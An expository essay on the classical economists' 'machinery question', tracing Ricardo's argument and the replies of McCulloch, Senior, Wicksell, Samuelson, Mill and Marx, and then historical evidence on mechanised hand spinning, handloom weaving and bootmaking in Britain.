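The new chapter shocked McCulloch. Ricardo had only recently won him over to the optimistic view, and in March 1821 McCulloch had written in the *Edinburgh Review* that no improvement in machinery could possibly reduce the demand for labour or the rate of wages. In June he wrote to Ricardo that a public recantation would encourage people who already thought political economy a fraud. If the new argument was sound, he added, "the laws against the Luddites are a disgrace to the Statute book". The Luddites had broken textile machinery in the 1810s.

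McCulloch thought the distinction between gross and net produce irrelevant. In his view, nobody would install a machine unless it made goods cheaper, and cheaper goods benefited everyone. Ricardo agreed that they benefited all buyers "as buyers", but he wanted to know whether there would be fewer buyers, since a weaver with no wages gains nothing from cheap cloth.

Ricardo and McCulloch argued in more detail about how long the machine would last, which Ricardo had forgotten to say. McCulloch reasoned as he had in his own example of a £20,000 machine. If the machine wore out in a year, its owner would have as much to spend on labour as before, and if it lasted longer, customers would have the savings to spend. He could not see why a durable machine should produce less than a flimsy one, since a granite dock holds as many ships as a brick one.

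Ricardo accepted the one-year case. He answered the rest by arguing that a machine lasting ten years needs much less set aside each year to replace it, so its owner can profit even if it produces much less, though it doesn't have to.

McCulloch then imagined an extreme case in which workers make 100,000 yards of cotton, of which the manufacturer keeps 10,000 as profit. The manufacturer replaces them with an everlasting machine that makes only his 10,000 yards. McCulloch argued that the price of cotton would rise, although Ricardo had said that machines lower prices. He said capital could not move in quickly enough to prevent this, because people do not change employments as easily as they walk from one room to another. This argument was awkward for an optimist, since the compensation theory depends on both capital and workers moving.

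Ricardo admitted that cotton might become slightly more expensive until new capital arrived. But he argued that the dismissed workers would stop buying corn and cloth, so the producers of those goods would have less to spend on cotton. He also thought total output could fall only if fewer people were working, so if McCulloch conceded that it could fall, he had conceded the argument. Ricardo added in passing that if machines could do all the work, there would be no demand for labour.

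Ricardo's argument was logically stronger. McCulloch admitted the "bare possibility" of bad consequences but conceded nothing specific about wages. However, Ricardo never answered McCulloch's question about whether a machine had ever reduced gross produce.

### Senior's two exceptions

Senior took up that question in 1830. His two exceptions were labour diverted to building the machine and a machine that uses up what workers would have consumed. He thought the second applied only to horses and working cattle.

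He explained the first case by restating Ricardo's example in numbers of people. A capitalist employs twenty men, who produce enough to support twenty-six, and six more who make things for his own use. The capitalist then has ten of the twenty build a machine. Once it is built, seven men using it can produce enough to support thirteen, so he can again employ six for himself. He is as well off as before, but the men's output now supports thirteen workers instead of twenty-six.

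Senior concluded from this, as Ricardo had not spelled out, that the harm comes from the cost of building the machine. He thought it a vulgar error to blame the machine's productive power. If the machine could support thirty men instead of thirteen, workers would gain as soon as it started. They would also gain if the capitalist built it out of profits, by using five of his six personal workers for two years. In Ricardo's version, the capitalist could pay for the £7,500 machine by giving up his £2,000 annual profit for just under four years, and the wages fund would not shrink.

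Senior thought that people usually built machines out of profits or rent, and that machines usually produced far more than they cost. He therefore denied that the first exception had "any practical importance" and did not believe there was any recorded case of inanimate machinery reducing the whole annual produce. His evidence was the growth of output in cotton and printing. This is good evidence about those two trades, but it does not directly measure the supply of food and other goods that workers lived on. Still, Ricardo had offered no example, and he had already conceded much of Senior's point in his remark about gradual invention.

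Senior conceded that wages fall if either exception occurs, and he thought the one about animals was then causing temporary misery in Ireland. The only other fall in wages he conceded was in particular trades, such as corkscrew making.

### Wicksell and the wage that restores employment

The Swedish economist Knut Wicksell raised a different objection. In a paper written in 1923 but not published until 1981, he agreed with Ricardo that labour-saving machinery can lower real wages. But he thought lower wages would bring the displaced workers back into employment and prevent any fall in total output.

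Ricardo's figures can illustrate the mechanism. At a wage of £26, the old method and the machine each yield £2,000 on £20,000 of capital. Suppose competition from the dismissed workers lowers the wage to £25, while the prices of goods and the machine stay the same. The old method employs 500 people, so its wage bill falls by £500 and its profit rises to £2,500. The machine needs only 212 people, so its profit rises to about £2,210. Hand labour is now the better investment, so some employers will stay with it or return to it, and they will go on hiring until the two methods pay equally well.

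This is a strong reply if employers can still choose between the two methods, but it is weaker once the machine exists, because the capitalist then has only £5,500 to spend on wages. He can hire 220 people at £25 each, or all 500 at £11. If the workers could live on £11 for a year, they could use the old buildings and tools to produce £15,000 worth of goods again, and the wages fund would return to £13,000. But if they need at least £26 to live, they can't get through the year on £11.

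So Wicksell's defence of employment and output depended on wages falling. It would not have reassured workers who asked Parliament for protection because machines were cutting their pay. Hansson (1983), in *Wicksell's Critique of Ricardo's Chapter “On Machinery”*, traces the disagreement to a difference between classical and neoclassical methods. Neoclassical economists such as Wicksell usually expect wages to adjust until everyone who wants a job has one. Ricardo started from a fund of goods and a customary wage, which together limit how many people employers can support.

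### Samuelson's defence

Paul Samuelson, the American economist who compared the machinery question to a Rorschach blot, came down on Ricardo's side. Samuelson (1988), in *Mathematical Vindication of Ricardo on Machinery*, showed that a machine can both hurt wages and reduce total output. He called a second article the following year *Ricardo Was Right!*

Wicksell had relied on the idea that competition leads to an efficient, or Pareto-optimal, result, in which nobody could be made better off without making somebody else worse off. He inferred that a profitable invention could not reduce total output. Samuelson used an example with robots to show that this does not follow. An efficient result can still have lower total output than before, or leave workers with a smaller share of it.

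Samuelson's defence of the fall in gross produce relies on Ricardo's assumption about population. Ricardo believed the number of workers adjusts until wages are at subsistence, just enough to maintain their families. If a machine pushes wages below that level, the working population shrinks until wages recover. In the running example, the £5,500 fund ends up supporting 212 people at £26 each. Everyone who remains has a job at the old wage, so an observer who looked only at unemployment and average pay would find nothing wrong. But total wages have fallen by more than any rise in rent and profit combined.

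*Professor Samuelson on Sraffa and the classical economists* (2007) calls this interpretation of the chapter highly questionable. Samuelson wanted a result in which everyone who seeks work finds it, but according to the article, the classical economists allowed for unemployment even under normal competition. Ricardo's language supports the objection, since he wrote that people were "thrown out of employment", not that they had disappeared. But Samuelson's result shows that Ricardo's conclusion does not depend on unemployment.

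Ricardo's result about population depends on the subsistence assumption, which does not describe modern economies well. If the population does not shrink when wages fall, the loss is more likely to appear as lower pay. Wicksell had already accepted this part of Ricardo's case.

### How long is "soon"?

The British economist John Hicks thought Ricardo had identified a real problem of timing. In *A Theory of Economic History* (1969), he argued that building machines uses up resources years before the machines have fully paid for themselves, so a period of heavy investment can hold back the demand for labour. In his account, higher profits later pay for more investment, and wages eventually rise. Hicks therefore accepted that workers could lose for a long time, but not that they had to lose permanently.

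Ricardo said only that savings would "soon" make up for the loss, but we can estimate how soon from his example. The wages fund has to grow by £7,500. If profits stay at 10 per cent and the capitalist saves half of them, putting every pound into wages, it takes about six and a half years. If he saves a quarter, it takes about thirteen. If half of the new capital goes into more machines, these times rise to about eleven and a half years and nearly twenty-three. The longer estimates are closer to Ricardo's expectations, because he thought that machines would take a growing share of new capital. All four estimates assume that no new workers arrive in the meantime, although Britain's population was growing quickly.

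## What did Mill and Marx add to the argument?

Ricardo argued that a profitable machine could shrink the fund that supports workers, and Senior replied that this almost never happened. John Stuart Mill, the philosopher and economist, largely agreed with both of them in *The Principles of Political Economy* (1848). According to *Wages and Capital*, a study of the wages-fund doctrine, Mill did little more than codify what economists already believed, but his version dominated their thinking for nearly a generation. Karl Marx, writing in the 1860s, used similar arithmetic to reach a much more pessimistic conclusion.

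### Mill's farm

Mill imagines a farmer who owns his land and has 2,000 quarters of corn, enough to support his labourers for a year. They grow 2,400 quarters, so his profit is 400, or 20 per cent. One year he has half of them make a permanent improvement to the land, after which he needs only half as many labourers. At the end of that year he has better land but only 1,000 quarters to pay wages with. If the land now yields 1,500 quarters a year, he replaces his 1,000 and keeps 500, a return of 25 per cent on his original capital. He is richer, although total output has fallen by 900 quarters and the corn for wages has halved.

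Unlike the capitalist in Ricardo's published example, Mill's farmer has an obvious reason to make the change. Mill also offered real cases, which Ricardo had not. He thought his example fitted the clearing of small farmers from the north of Scotland, and Ireland after the famine, where land that had fed people was now used for cattle. But these cases resemble Senior's exception for animals, and neither involves a machine.

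Mill also rejected two of the optimists' favourite arguments. He agreed that the cotton trade employed far more people than it had before mechanisation, but argued that if its capital came out of other trades, workers as a whole had gained nothing. He also did not think it enough that buyers of cheaper goods had money left over, because their spending could not produce more goods unless somebody had the capital to make them, and meanwhile the dismissed workers were buying less. The second objection assumes that all the capital available for hiring people is already in use. If mills are half idle, extra spending can put people to work straight away.

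Mill still doubted that improvements often hurt workers as a whole, even temporarily. Like Ricardo, he thought that owners introduced them gradually and paid for them mostly out of new savings. Expensive machinery also tended to appear in countries where circulating capital was growing quickly. The closest he came to an exception was the railway mania of 1845. He thought that if companies had kept to schedule on every line Parliament approved, they would probably have cut into the funds that employed workers, but diverting so much capital proved too difficult.

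Mill expected any loss to be temporary. He thought the farmer would replace the missing 1,000 quarters "in a few years" if he saved his extra 100 quarters of profit each year. This would actually take ten years, or about six if the new capital earned 20 per cent and the farmer saved all of that too.

Ricardo had opposed discouraging machinery in any way, but Mill thought that if investment in machines ever seriously reduced the funds for supporting labour, legislators should slow that investment. Some group of workers almost always lost their jobs even when total employment held up, and Mill wrote that "there cannot be a more legitimate object of the legislator's care" than their interests. He did not propose a particular measure.

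Later in the same book, Mill questioned whether all the inventions so far had "lightened the day's toil of any human being". He wrote that they had allowed a larger population to live the same life of drudgery, while manufacturers made fortunes and the middle classes became more comfortable. He thought workers would benefit properly only with fairer institutions and slower population growth. This is consistent with his view of employment, since people can keep their jobs without their work getting easier.

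Marx quoted this remark at the start of the chapter on machinery in *Capital* (1867). He replied that employers bought machines not to lighten anyone's work but to make goods more cheaply, so that workers would spend less of the day earning their own keep and more of it producing profit.

### Marx's carpet factory

*Capital* makes separate claims about employment, wages and control at work, and evidence for one may have little bearing on the others. On employment, Marx set out to refute the idea that machinery always "sets free" enough capital to re-employ the workers it displaces. He listed Mill among the economists who believed this, which was unfair because Mill had written that an improvement "has not set at liberty any capital".

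In Marx's example, a carpet manufacturer employs 100 workers at £30 a year each. He dismisses 50 of them and spends their wages on a machine.

| Pounds | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Raw materials | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Machinery | 0 | 1,500 |
| Wages | 3,000 | 1,500 |
| Total capital | 6,000 | 6,000 |

Marx called money spent on wages variable capital, and money spent on machines and materials constant capital. Here £1,500 has changed from variable to constant capital. It has been spent on the machine, so it can't also be used to employ the dismissed men. If the machine cost only £1,000, the other £500 would be enough to employ about sixteen of them at most, and fewer in practice because some of it would have to be spent on materials.

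Marx also argued, as Hobson later would, that building machines cannot replace all the jobs the machines destroy. Because each machine lasts for years, the mechanics who build them have steady work only if one manufacturer after another dismisses people and buys machines. Meanwhile, the 50 dismissed carpet makers stop buying £1,500 worth of food and other goods a year, so other people may lose their jobs too.

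This is a good argument against the claim that the old wage money is still available. It does not refute compensation through higher sales and new investment, because Marx kept total capital fixed and gave the factory no extra raw materials to make more carpets. He also did not consider where the savings would go. If the machine lasts ten years, it costs £150 a year to replace, and the yearly cost of the carpets falls from £6,000 to £4,650. The £1,350 saved goes to the manufacturer as profit or to buyers through lower prices, and either may spend or invest it in ways that create jobs.

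Marx accepted that displaced workers could find jobs through "new and additional capital". In his example, a business spends £500 a week, £300 of it on 300 workers. After it mechanises, only a fifth of its capital goes on wages, so £500 employs 100 people. If its capital grows to £1,500, it employs 300 again, and at £2,000 it employs 400. Marx insisted that this had nothing to do with the compensation theory, though his disagreement with that theory is partly about terminology.

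Marx's more substantial objection was that new capital would have created jobs anyway. If it first has to absorb workers displaced by machines, the total demand for labour is no higher than before. Mill's answer was that much of the new capital would not have existed without the improvements, because it came from the extra profits they earned. Marx himself thought that the first firms to mechanise made extraordinary profits, which sped up investment.

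Mill and Marx therefore disagreed largely about amounts. Mill doubted that fixed capital was growing faster than circulating capital in any country. Marx estimated that wages had fallen from half of the capital in spinning in the early eighteenth century to an eighth in his own day. The two claims are not quite comparable, because Marx counted raw cotton as constant capital, while Mill's fixed capital excludes materials.

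Marx's employment figures only partly support his argument. He found in the 1861 census that gas, telegraphs, photography, steam navigation and railways employed 94,145 people in England and Wales, while 1.2 million worked as servants. These new industries had absorbed few people so far, but new industries usually start small. Marx also reported that British cotton factories lost about 50,000 workers between 1861 and 1868 while adding 1.6 million spindles. However, the American Civil War had interrupted their cotton supply during those years, and the factories still employed more people in 1868 than in 1857.

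### The reserve army

Marx's theory of wages depends on what he called the industrial reserve army, the unemployed and half-employed people whom employers can hire when trade improves. He thought capitalism kept creating this surplus because the demand for labour grew more slowly than capital. In his example, capital triples from £6,000 to £18,000 while the part spent on wages falls from a half to a fifth, so total wages rise only from £3,000 to £3,600. If the number of people looking for work grows by more than 20 per cent, some of them will be unemployed at the old wage.

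Marx distinguished several groups within the reserve army of labour. Factories dismissed and rehired some workers as trade changed, and many boys lost their places when they grew up. Farm labourers were ready to move to the towns whenever jobs appeared there. Others, especially people who worked at home in declining trades, had irregular employment, very long hours and very low pay.

Marx rejected Ricardo's view that changes in population bring wages back to subsistence, because a boom would be over long before any extra children were old enough to work. In his account, wages rise when a boom draws in the reserve, and employers respond by investing less or buying machines. His example was English farms between 1849 and 1859. Weekly wages in Wiltshire rose from 7s. to 8s., and farmers brought in machinery until they had more labourers than they needed. This is Ricardo's argument about low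 wages and steam engines in reverse. But Marx illustrated his argument more than he tested it, because he gave no figures for the machines or for the labourers they replaced.

Marx's theory does not require wages to fall continually. He wrote that after a boom they might settle below, at or above their old level. He also wrote that as capital accumulated, the worker's lot must get worse "be his payment high or low". Wage statistics cannot refute that claim, because it applies whatever workers are paid, but they can test his narrower claim that the reserve army keeps wages from rising far enough to threaten profits. The best evidence would show whether unemployment holds wages down and whether employers mechanise after wages rise.

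### Skill and discipline

Marx's view of control at work drew on two writers who admired factories. One was Charles Babbage, the mathematician who designed early mechanical computers. Babbage argued that an employer who divides a job into steps can buy exactly as much skill as each step needs. In English pin-making, pay ranged from 4½ to 72 pence a day. The three best-paid steps took about a seventeenth of the working time. More than half the time went on fixing heads to pins, which paid a woman about 15 pence a day. The labour for a pound of pins cost about 13 pence. Babbage calculated that it would have cost 46 pence if one man, skilled enough to earn 72 pence a day, had done every step at the same speed.

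Andrew Ure, who toured the manufacturing districts in the 1830s, thought machines were making this division by skill obsolete. Manufacturers took any step that required unusual dexterity away from skilled workers and gave it to a machine that a child could watch. The self-acting mule, a largely automatic spinning machine, let them dismiss most of the men and keep teenagers and children. One mill owner near Stockport expected to save £50 a week by doing without nearly forty men.

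Mill owners had commissioned the self-acting mule after a series of strikes, and Ure thought its success proved that "the refractory hand of labour will always be taught docility". Marx quoted this as an admission that machines were weapons against strikes. He also cited the testimony of James Nasmyth, the inventor of the steam hammer, who had introduced automatic tools after the engineers' strikes of 1851, halved his workforce of 1,500 men and increased his profits. Marx argued that the workers who remained lost bargaining power because others could quickly learn their jobs. They also had to keep up with the machine and obey factory rules enforced by fines, a discipline he compared to that of a barracks.

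These sources are good evidence of what some employers wanted, but weaker evidence of what happened to workers generally. Marx himself noticed that Ure claimed that strikes both sped up and delayed mechanisation. Ure also reported that the spinners of fine yarn who kept their jobs still earned high wages, because their employers wanted careful work. A machine could therefore weaken a union without cutting the pay of everyone who stayed.

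Machinery could also create skilled work. Marx described a small, better-educated group of engineers and mechanics who looked after it. Adler, in *Marx machines and skill*, cites the sociologist Daniel Bell's view that Marx had two accounts of class, one based partly on the loss of skill and another that was more complex. A historian testing the claims about control would need evidence on training, turnover, fines and the pace of work, because average wages could rise while all of these got worse for workers.

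### Can capital grow fast enough?

The main economic reply to Marx on wages is that they can rise despite labour-saving machines if capital keeps growing. The average wage is *vK*/*N*, where *K* is total capital, *v* is the proportion of it spent on wages and *N* is the number of workers. Machines reduce *v*, but the average wage still rises if *K* grows enough to outweigh both that and any increase in *N*. In Marx's example of capital tripling, the average wage of 100 workers would rise from £30 to £36. If there were 130 workers, it would fall to just under £28.

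The speed of the change matters a great deal. On Marx's figures for spinning, where *v* fell from a half to an eighth, capital had to quadruple to keep total wages the same. Over 150 years, that requires growth of a little under 1 per cent a year, plus enough to match any growth in the workforce. Over thirty years, it would require about 4.7 per cent a year, plus the same allowance for the workforce.

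Marx agreed that rapid investment could raise wages, but thought the rise would stop once it cut too far into profits. The reply is that higher productivity raises this limit. Suppose a worker produces £50 worth of goods a year, after the cost of materials, and earns £30. A machine raises his output to £100, and his pay rises to £50. He earns two-thirds more, and his employer has £50 left instead of £20. Both gain as long as the employer's extra £30 covers the machine's cost and a normal profit on it, even though the worker's share of output has fallen from 60 to 50 per cent.

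Marx also doubted that growth would be steady. He counted 28 years of depression and stagnation in the cotton trade between 1815 and 1863, and only 20 of revival and prosperity. Even if capital grew fast enough on average, a worker dismissed in a slump still had to survive until the next boom. Economic historians have since used national data on wages and output to study whether capital did grow fast enough in Britain.

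The reply also depends on production still needing workers. If *v* fell to zero, the formula would give a wage of zero no matter how much capital there was.

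## What happened to workers whose trades were mechanised?

The economists invented most of their examples, such as a farm, a carpet factory and a stocking trade. Historians have since reconstructed what happened in three real trades, with very different outcomes. Hand spinners lost their work, and many found little to replace it. Handloom weavers kept their work for decades but lost most of their pay. Bootmakers, who first faced machines in the 1850s, mostly kept their jobs, and those who lost out were the young men who would once have followed them into the trade.

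### Hand spinners

Before the 1770s, women and children in most parts of Britain spun wool, flax and cotton into yarn at home. A local dealer supplied the fibre and paid them by the amount they spun. In *A Historical Episode of Job-Destroying Technology* (*Past & Present*, 2026), a systematic study of what happened to these spinners, the economic historian Benjamin Schneider puts their number at about 700,000 around 1770. They made up 8 per cent of the British population, probably more than worked in any other employment outside agriculture. Many spun part-time, when farms had no work for them. *Stranded spinsters* (Humphries and Schneider, 2018) estimates that more than 500,000 spinners would have been needed in 1750 if all of them had worked full-time.

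Machines rapidly cut the labour needed to spin cotton. According to Acemoglu and Johnson, spinning 100 pounds of cotton had once taken 50,000 hours or more, but took 2,000 by 1780, 1,000 by about 1790 and 300 by about 1795, when one worker could do what had once taken more than 160. Wool and flax followed. In 1794 a critic of wool-spinning machines, whose complaint Fordham University reproduces, wrote that twenty girls now did the work of 2,000 women and children. He may have exaggerated, but Schneider also finds that output per spinner rose more than a hundredfold between 1760 and 1830. Sales of yarn would have had to grow just as much to keep everyone spinning, but Britain's imports of raw cotton grew less than twelvefold between the early 1790s and the early 1830s, from 26 million to 300 million pounds a year.

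Nobody collected unemployment statistics, so Schneider used more than 200 written sources that mention what work women could get. Around 1770 the agricultural writer Arthur Young toured England and found work for women widely available, with spinning in more than half of the places he described. In 1797 Frederick Eden, who surveyed the condition of the poor, still found only a handful of places where work was scarce or seasonal. By 1834 work for women was scarcer. Of the 1,563 parishes that answered a Poor Law Commission survey, 34 per cent reported little or irregular work for women, and 14 per cent reported none. A further 19 per cent reported only seasonal work, though some of these parishes are also counted in the 34 per cent.

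These surveys covered different places, so Schneider also compared parishes that appear in both Young's books and the 1834 replies. Around 1770 women could find work in all of these parishes, and only one reported that it was scarce or irregular. More than 40 per cent had spinning work for women. In 1834 none mentioned spinning, half had little or irregular work for women, and more than a fifth had seasonal work.

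### Did weaving absorb the spinners?

Historians used to be more optimistic about displaced workers. J. L. and Barbara Hammond, whose 1919 account Acemoglu and Johnson quote, thought that an expansion of trade "soon absorbed" displaced spinners because weaving had room for all of them. This is plausible for Lancashire, where cheap new yarn created demand for weavers and a beginner could learn the work quickly at home. Duncan Bythell, the historian of the handloom weavers, found that many former spinners took up weaving.

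Some families already did both spinning and weaving, so they could make up for lost spinning income by weaving more. In *Origin of the New System of Manufacture* (1828), William Radcliffe recalled his father working at the loom while his mother taught him to card and spin.

Local reports from the 1790s, collected in an older history called *The Industrial Revolution*, describe both gains and losses for workers. In some places weaving paid so well that women and children no longer cared to "rival a woollen jenny". At Pucklechurch, near Bristol, the machines drove out the less skilled spinners, and the others had to spin finer thread, which meant more work for the same money. The same history concludes that mechanisation and the movement of the wool industry to Yorkshire left thousands of families in the rural south in deep poverty.

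The national figures don't support the Hammonds. Between 1788 and 1820 the number of cotton handloom weavers rose from 108,000 to 240,000. Even if former spinners had taken all 132,000 extra jobs, most would still have needed other work. The entire cotton industry, including the factories, employed about 366,000 people in 1820, roughly half as many as had once spun by hand.

The spinning factories created few jobs. Schneider reports that in 1851 less than 1 per cent of the population worked in factory jobs created directly by the new technology. Britain then had about 21 million people, so this was at most 210,000 jobs, and men and boys held more than half of them.

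Those jobs were also far from many hand spinners, who lived all over the country, including East Anglia and the West Country. The first mills stood beside fast rivers, often in remote parts of the Peak District and Lancashire. Mill wages in the 1790s were about twice what hand spinners had usually earned, according to Humphries and Schneider. But a farm labourer's wife in Suffolk could hardly take a mill job unless her whole family moved, and the mills had little work for her husband. Employers had so much trouble recruiting that many used pauper apprentices, orphans with no family to keep them elsewhere.

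### What the spinners' families lost

Historians disagree about how well spinning had paid. Schneider, in *Spinning the Industrial Revolution*, describes the earnings as modest but valuable to poor households, and finds that dealers could act together to hold them down. Robert Allen, another economic historian, thinks spinners' wages had risen enough to make even inefficient machines worth using. But he agrees with Schneider that many spinners lost their work to machines, and in *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom* (2016) he calls this the first large-scale technological unemployment. He quotes the radical journalist William Cobbett, who in the 1820s passed through a Gloucestershire village that had spun yarn for the blanket makers of Witney. The work had gone, and Cobbett described the women and girls, in mock dialect, as a "surplus popalashon".

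Without women's income from spinning, families depended on the husband's wage. Many historians explain the male-breadwinner family by rising male pay, which let wives give up paid work. Humphries and Schneider (2021), in *Gender Equality, Growth, and How a Technological Trap Destroyed Female Work*, argue instead that spinning work disappeared before men earned enough to support a family alone. Many households turned to poor relief. Parliament had investigated the effects of spinning machines in Lancashire in 1780 but did nothing. Humphries and Schneider suggest that it tolerated the women's losses partly because cheap yarn raised male weavers' earnings.

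Other causes probably contributed to the shortage of work in 1834. Crop farms were hiring fewer people, and the commissioners were asking about the sources of poverty, which may have encouraged gloomy replies. The surveys also cannot show how many women were unemployed, since few had a single occupation. Officials would not have counted a woman who lost her winter spinning but still worked at harvest, though she was underemployed. Parishes complained of having no work for women, and several blamed the loss of spinning without being asked about it. This is hard to reconcile with some scholars' argument that women chose housework or leisure over paid work. *Technological unemployment in the British industrial revolution* (2023), an earlier version of Schneider's study, dates the damage from the 1780s until at least the mid-1830s, long enough for a woman who lost her work at the start to have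 grown old.

### Handloom weavers

Spinning machines made handloom weavers prosperous. Around 1770 a weaver in Lancashire earned about as much as a building labourer. By the early nineteenth century, according to Allen, weavers earned two or three times as much, and about one British man in ten was weaving cotton. In their best years, they are said to have earned 40 shillings for a four-day week.

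Handloom weavers' average weekly earnings then fell from 240 pence in 1806 to 99 pence in 1820 and 75 pence in 1830. Acemoglu and Johnson take these figures from a series that the statistician G. H. Wood published in 1910. The number of weavers rose from 184,000 in 1806 to 240,000 in 1820 and stayed near that level until 1831. A handloom weaver earned twice as much as a cotton factory worker in 1806, but a fifth less by 1820.

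Food did not get cheaper as weavers' wages fell, and consumer prices overall were about 10 per cent higher in the early to mid-1820s than in the early 1800s. In 1835 a parliamentary committee calculated how many pounds of flour, oatmeal, potatoes or meat a weaver's weekly earnings would buy, and averaged the four. The average fell from 281 pounds in 1797–1804 to 103 pounds in 1818–25. Potatoes dominate this average, but it still shows a large fall in weavers' purchasing power.

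The figures are less precise than they look. Weavers were paid by the piece, so income varied with skill and effort, and as rates fell many worked longer. By the 1830s people spoke of weavers working fourteen to sixteen hours a day, six days a week. Bythell also warned that official inquiries were held because weavers were petitioning for help, which gave witnesses a reason to exaggerate. But the Hammonds found similar accounts in letters from people with no sympathy for the weavers. Allen checked the wage reports by subtracting the cost of the yarn and the manufacturer's expenses and income from the price of a standard cloth. The remainder, which went to the weaver, rose and fell much as the reports suggest.

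### How much did the power loom explain?

There were very few power looms when hand weavers' pay began to fall, so they probably did not start the decline. We can use Allen's figures to estimate how much hand labour each loom could replace. A good hand weaver passed the shuttle across the loom about 65 times a minute, allowing for stoppages, and wove for 47.5 hours a week. The power looms of about 1820 were no faster, but a factory could run them for perhaps thirteen hours a day, six days a week, so each could do the work of about 1.6 hand weavers. By the early 1830s, faster looms could each do the work of about 1.9 to 2.5 hand weavers.

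| Year | Power looms | Hand weavers they could match | Handloom weavers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1813 | 2,400 | at most 4,000 | 212,000 |
| 1820 | 14,150 | 23,000 | 240,000 |
| 1833 | 100,000 | 190,000–250,000 | 200,000–250,000 |

Hand weavers' weekly pay fell by 141 pence between 1806 and 1820, and by only another 24 pence in the following decade. So about 85 per cent of the fall came when power looms could do the work of no more than a tenth of the hand weavers. The historian David Landes, whom Acemoglu and Johnson cite, thought that by the mid-1820s power looms were much more productive than this estimate assumes, with each doing the work of up to 7½ hand weavers. Even if every power loom in 1820 had been that productive, together they would have done the work of fewer than half the hand weavers.

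Easy entry to the trade probably hurt hand weavers more at first than power looms did. A loom was cheap and the work was quick to learn, so the high pay of the boom years drew people in, and they kept coming after pay had started to fall. The 56,000 hand weavers added between 1806 and 1820 could produce more than twice as much cloth as all the power looms of 1820. Weavers who worked longer hours to make up for lower rates added still more cloth.

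War and peace also affected the weavers. By 1814–16 cotton goods made up 42 per cent of British exports, so weavers depended heavily on foreign buyers. Allen dates the reversal of their fortunes from the end of the war in 1815, when discharged soldiers were also looking for work. But in Wood's series pay had been falling since 1806, so peace can't be the whole explanation either.

Acemoglu and Johnson put more weight on the power loom, quoting the historian E. H. Hunt, who thought the mechanisation of weaving after 1820 did most to force wages down. But most of the fall, measured in pence, had happened by 1820, so the loom's main effect may have been to prevent a recovery. An earlier drop in weavers' earnings, in 1803, was brief. By the 1820s factories could supply any increase in demand, so a revival of trade no longer had to raise the price of hand weaving.

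Machinery also played an indirect role, since spinning machines made possible the boom in yarn that drew so many people into weaving. Allen argues that the weavers' high pay then brought the power loom into use. William Horrocks's loom of 1803 made only 35 passes of the shuttle a minute, about half the speed of a good hand weaver. It was still profitable because hand-woven cloth was expensive, women operated the loom for lower wages, and a new machine for preparing the thread let one woman mind two looms. Allen calculates that if hand weavers had earned only a labourer's wage, a power loom would have needed about 64 passes a minute to be worth installing, a speed he says looms reached in 1822.

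The power looms that wove cotton needed only minor changes to weave linen, yet in the 1840s linen manufacturers in Ulster still used hand weavers, whose wages were very low. Power looms spread there only after the Irish famine, when the labour force had shrunk and wages had risen.

### Why didn't the weavers leave?

Landes blamed the slow decline of handloom weaving partly on the "obstinacy and tenacity" of men who would not give up their independence for better-paid factory work. Some weavers surely felt this way. A woman weaving on power looms in about 1818 earned 11 shillings a week, more than an average hand weaver made two years later.

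Few factory jobs were open to hand weavers. Between 1806 and 1820 the number of cotton factory workers grew from 90,000 to 126,000. If hand weavers had taken all 36,000 new jobs, more than 200,000 of them would still have been at their looms. Only about 11,000 people worked in power-loom weaving in 1820, and mill owners mostly wanted women for it. Spinning, the work closest to weaving, was already largely mechanised. Acemoglu and Johnson add that enclosure, which had turned common land into private farms, probably made it harder to return to working the land. Bythell thought that weavers left the trade slowly until factories of all kinds expanded in the 1820s.

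The weavers' experience resembles the adjustment through lower wages that Wicksell later described. The lower wages kept them employed for a time, but left them with perhaps a quarter of what the trade had paid in its best years. Anyone judging the effect of machinery by the number of weavers in 1820 would have thought the trade was healthy.

### Bootmakers

Victorian bootmaking is easier to study because machines arrived when the census was recording everyone's occupation. England had about 220,000 bootmakers in 1851, around one worker in thirty. A single craftsman might cut the leather, stitch the upper and attach the sole. Then manufacturers adapted the sewing machine to heavy leather. Organised workers kept it out of England in 1855, but factories were using it by 1858. Faster stitching put pressure on the factories to speed up the other steps.

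Workers using the new methods could make more than four times as much, according to a 2026 report on the research in the newsletter Platypus Economics. Yet there were still about 213,000 bootmakers in 1911, though their work had changed almost completely. Vipond (2024), in *Technological unemployment in Victorian Britain*, finds that 152,000 artisan jobs disappeared, while 144,000 jobs were created for managers, clerks, and machinists, riveters and other specialists.

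Population growth helped to keep the total steady. If output per worker across the whole trade rose fourfold, bootmakers in 1911 would have made nearly four times as many boots as in 1851. England's population roughly doubled over the same period, so, leaving exports aside, each person would have bought only about twice as many boots. This is very close to Ricardo's stocking trade, where half the workers lost their jobs, except that in England the added population bought half the boots.

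From 1851, householders described occupations in their own words on census forms, but clerks sorted the answers into about 800 industries, so a hand-stitcher and a machinist were both recorded as bootmakers. *Granular Occupational Data in 19th Century Britain* (Vipond, 2022) extracts about 15,000 more detailed categories from the original wording. For example, "boot and shoe binder" becomes "binder", and "boot & shoe rivetter" becomes "riveter". Software sorted some 180 million individual records from between 1851 and 1911, using enough task names to cover at least 95 per cent of the people in each industry.

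In preliminary results, *Technological Unemployment in Victorian Britain* (Vipond, 2020) estimated that about 30,000 women suffered technological unemployment and that machines or reorganisation displaced 110,000 men. Vipond then linked records of the same person from one census to the next, which changed the interpretation of these totals. The linked records showed that established bootmakers, particularly men, rarely lost their jobs. The old jobs disappeared mainly because young men stopped taking them. Those already in the trade could go on serving the customers who still wanted handmade boots.

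The women's experience was harsher. Binders, who were mostly women, sewed the uppers together by hand, and nearly every county lost about 90 per cent of them. The new sewing machinists were also mostly women, but their jobs were heavily concentrated in Leicestershire and Northamptonshire. A binder in Devon would have had to move across the country for one of these jobs. Women are also harder to follow between censuses, because most changed their surname when they married, so the finding that existing workers kept their places is less certain for women.

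The method has other limits. Some people described their work in detail, while others wrote only "cordwainer", an old word for a shoemaker, which does not reveal what tasks they did. A census every ten years can miss a spell of unemployment. The occupation entries also omit pay and hours, so a bootmaker who stayed in the trade on half his old income would look the same as one who prospered. Similar records for the handloom weavers of 1806 and 1820 would have shown few signs of trouble. Vipond's study shows that machines rarely drove men out of bootmaking, but it leaves open how well those who stayed lived.

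### Speed, alternatives and who could move

The speed of job losses explains much of the difference between spinners and bootmakers. Suppose people work in a trade for forty years and their ages are evenly spread. If no one new joins, retirement alone shrinks the trade by 2.5 per cent of its original size each year. Bootmaking lost about two-thirds of its old artisan jobs over sixty years, or just over 1 per cent a year, so retirement could account for the whole decline. Cotton spinning machines cut the labour needed by 85 per cent in the fifteen years after 1780 alone, far faster than any plausible rate of retirement.

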